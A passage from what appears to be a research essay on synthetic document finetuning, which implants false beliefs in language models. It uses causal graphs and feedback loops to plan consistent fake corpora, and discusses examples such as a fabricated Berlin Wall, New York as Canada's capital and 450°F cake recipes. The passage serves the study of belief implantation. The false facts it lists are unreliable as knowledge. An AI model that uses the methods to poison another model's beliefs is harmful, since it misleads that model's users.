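McCarthy also described the qualification problem, which is that any rule about an action depends on too many conditions to list. Turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. The arrows in a causal graph also depend on unstated conditions. A hotter oven shortens the baking time if the tin has the usual thickness and the thermostat works, and a tester can always ask about a bakery where one of these conditions fails.

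The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a more general reason to doubt that any list could be complete. He argued that we test our beliefs against evidence as a group. When an observation conflicts with them, we have to change at least one, but the observation doesn't determine which, and we can keep almost any belief by giving up enough others. Hase and colleagues use the image of a web of belief, from a book by Quine and Joseph Ullian, in which core beliefs are harder to overturn than those at the edge. They ask what would follow if the Moon were made of cheese. One possibility is that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and officials reported it as rock.

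One false fact that Slocum and colleagues implanted shows how far such repairs can spread. In this version of history, Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall in 1961, and workers built a real one only in late 1989, after staged celebrations. The documents can include claims that someone paid a Berliner to lie about her memories and that the old photographs are forgeries. But each repair gives the model less reason to trust witnesses and archives, which also support the rest of its knowledge of the twentieth century. An opponent could then ask why the model still believes in the Berlin airlift, since that belief rests on the same kinds of evidence.

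A defender of the method can reply that most effects fade with distance. Suppose that each variable affects three others and passes on 30% of a change to each. Five steps away, each of 243 variables moves by about 0.24% of the original change. The expected weight of evidence from one observation shrinks roughly with the square of the change, so if the 243 observations were independent, together they would provide about 0.14% as much evidence as one direct observation of the target fact. People also never ask about most remote consequences. Hase and colleagues similarly argue that models that act in the world can't use unlimited computation to keep their beliefs coherent.

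The reply works for ordinary causes, but not for every kind of link. Definitions and sums pass on a change in full, however long the chain. Some physical processes, such as the Earth's fall into the Sun, amplify changes. Thresholds can too, as when a few votes decide who governs.

It also works less well against a questioner who looks for contradictions. Suppose the corpus covers 95% of the consequences a questioner might raise. Four questions chosen at random would expose a gap 19% of the time, and fifty would expose one 92% of the time. A good opponent would go straight to the largest effects and the exact links instead of choosing at random. Slocum and colleagues' debates lasted only four turns, so they are weak evidence about a patient opponent. Such an opponent might also reject the vague answers that SDF models gave when confronted with outside facts.

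A user can also expose a conflict unintentionally. One of Sutradhar and Roger's false facts is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A question about the best ferry routes for seeing the skyline assumes the city's real location, so a model that believes the false fact has to correct the user. On questions that assume the real world, models trained by ordinary SDF on a single fact did better than the prompt-conditioned model for every class of fact.

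The same example shows that testers have to make stipulations too. One test question asks for the highest national capital in North America and expects the answer New York. But the Himalayas are in Asia, and the false fact doesn't specify whether the city is still in North America.

### Feedback

A target fact can also have consequences that undermine it. The full cake recipe uses a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Suppose that ordinary recipes use two teaspoons, a sixth of that amount, and that all vanilla goes into cakes. Suppose also that the amount growers supply rises with the square root of the price, while the amount bakers use falls by the same factor. If bakers want six times as much vanilla at the old price, the price settles at six times its old level. Bakers then use only about five teaspoons per cake, so the target fact is no longer true.

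The writer can fix the recipe at a quarter of a cup by intervention, which removes the arrow from price to recipe. The price then has to rise 36-fold before growers supply enough, and the writer has to explain in the documents why bakers keep paying it. It would be better to assume new plantations or a cheap substitute.

Expectations create loops of this kind in many social facts. The false fact about Fibonacci ratios is an example, because traders who expect prices to turn at certain levels may place their orders there. Let e be the share of orders that traders expect at those levels and s the actual share. In a settled market, the two are equal. Here are two invented rules:

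```
self-reinforcing:   s = 0.8 if e is at least 0.4, otherwise 0.1     -->  s = 0.1 or s = 0.8
self-defeating:     s = 0.1 if e is at least 0.4, otherwise 0.8     -->  no solution
```

Beckers and colleagues note that models with loops can have several solutions or none. The first rule has several, so the pattern can be rare or common depending on where the market starts. The second has none, because professional traders exploit the pattern whenever it becomes well known, which destroys it until people forget. Both rules have the same graph, with an arrow from expectations to orders and another one back.

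The universe context specifies the first rule by stating that the pattern grows stronger as more traders recognise it. An economist might find the second rule more plausible, especially since the same text describes a hedge fund profiting from the pattern.

Even the direction of the arrows can be unclear when variables reach equilibrium together. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) points out that an equation such as X₁ − X₂ = 0 doesn't by itself show which variable affects the other. That depends on the other equations and on which variables come from outside the system. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) offers a notation for systems at equilibrium that pairs each constraint with the interventions under which it holds. For example, the supply of vanilla normally matches demand, but this constraint can fail if a government fixes the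 price.

Giving each variable a date, as with the burnt cakes, removes many loops, but the writer then has to choose a starting point and date the documents to match. If the target fact is supposed to describe a lasting state, it must also be one the process settles into.

### Which facts suit the method

The table orders some of the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted by how nearly each one determines a single world.

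| Target fact | Class | What the writer still has to stipulate |
|---|---|---|
| A golfer turned down a breakaway tour | Before the cutoff | His reasons, and little else |
| Roman concrete absorbs methane | Subtle | How much and how fast |
| Kansas approved the abortion amendment | Before the cutoff | A different campaign, and county totals that add up |
| Bakers recommend 450°F for cakes | Egregious | Why the cakes don't burn, and where the vanilla comes from |
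| Traders favour Fibonacci prices | Subtle | The direction of the feedback and its starting point |
| New Zealand has a third main island | Egregious | A new map, with all its sums |
| The Berlin Wall was a fabrication | Egregious | Whom to trust about anything else |
| Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Egregious | Most of physics |
| Arithmetic varies from place to place | Egregious | Nothing would help |

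Causal graphs work best for dated events and narrow technical claims. They also work for established practices and social facts if the writer stipulates a good deal. Geographic facts need constraints as well as causal arrows. It is better to choose a different target fact than a law of nature or a fact of arithmetic.

This order roughly follows plausibility, which is a problem for the method because SDF already implants the more plausible facts fairly reliably without a graph. Models also seem to accept such facts with little scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues started each document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Even warnings that identified the false details weakened belief only in egregious facts.

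The method is therefore most useful for facts that are hard to believe but describe a fairly definite world, such as the cake recipe. Comparing the recipe with the gravity law could also help explain why egregious beliefs fail. If a corpus planned from a graph helped the belief about cakes survive criticism but not the belief about gravity, missing consequences would be a likely cause of the earlier failures with cakes. If it helped neither, the models may remember the true facts too well.
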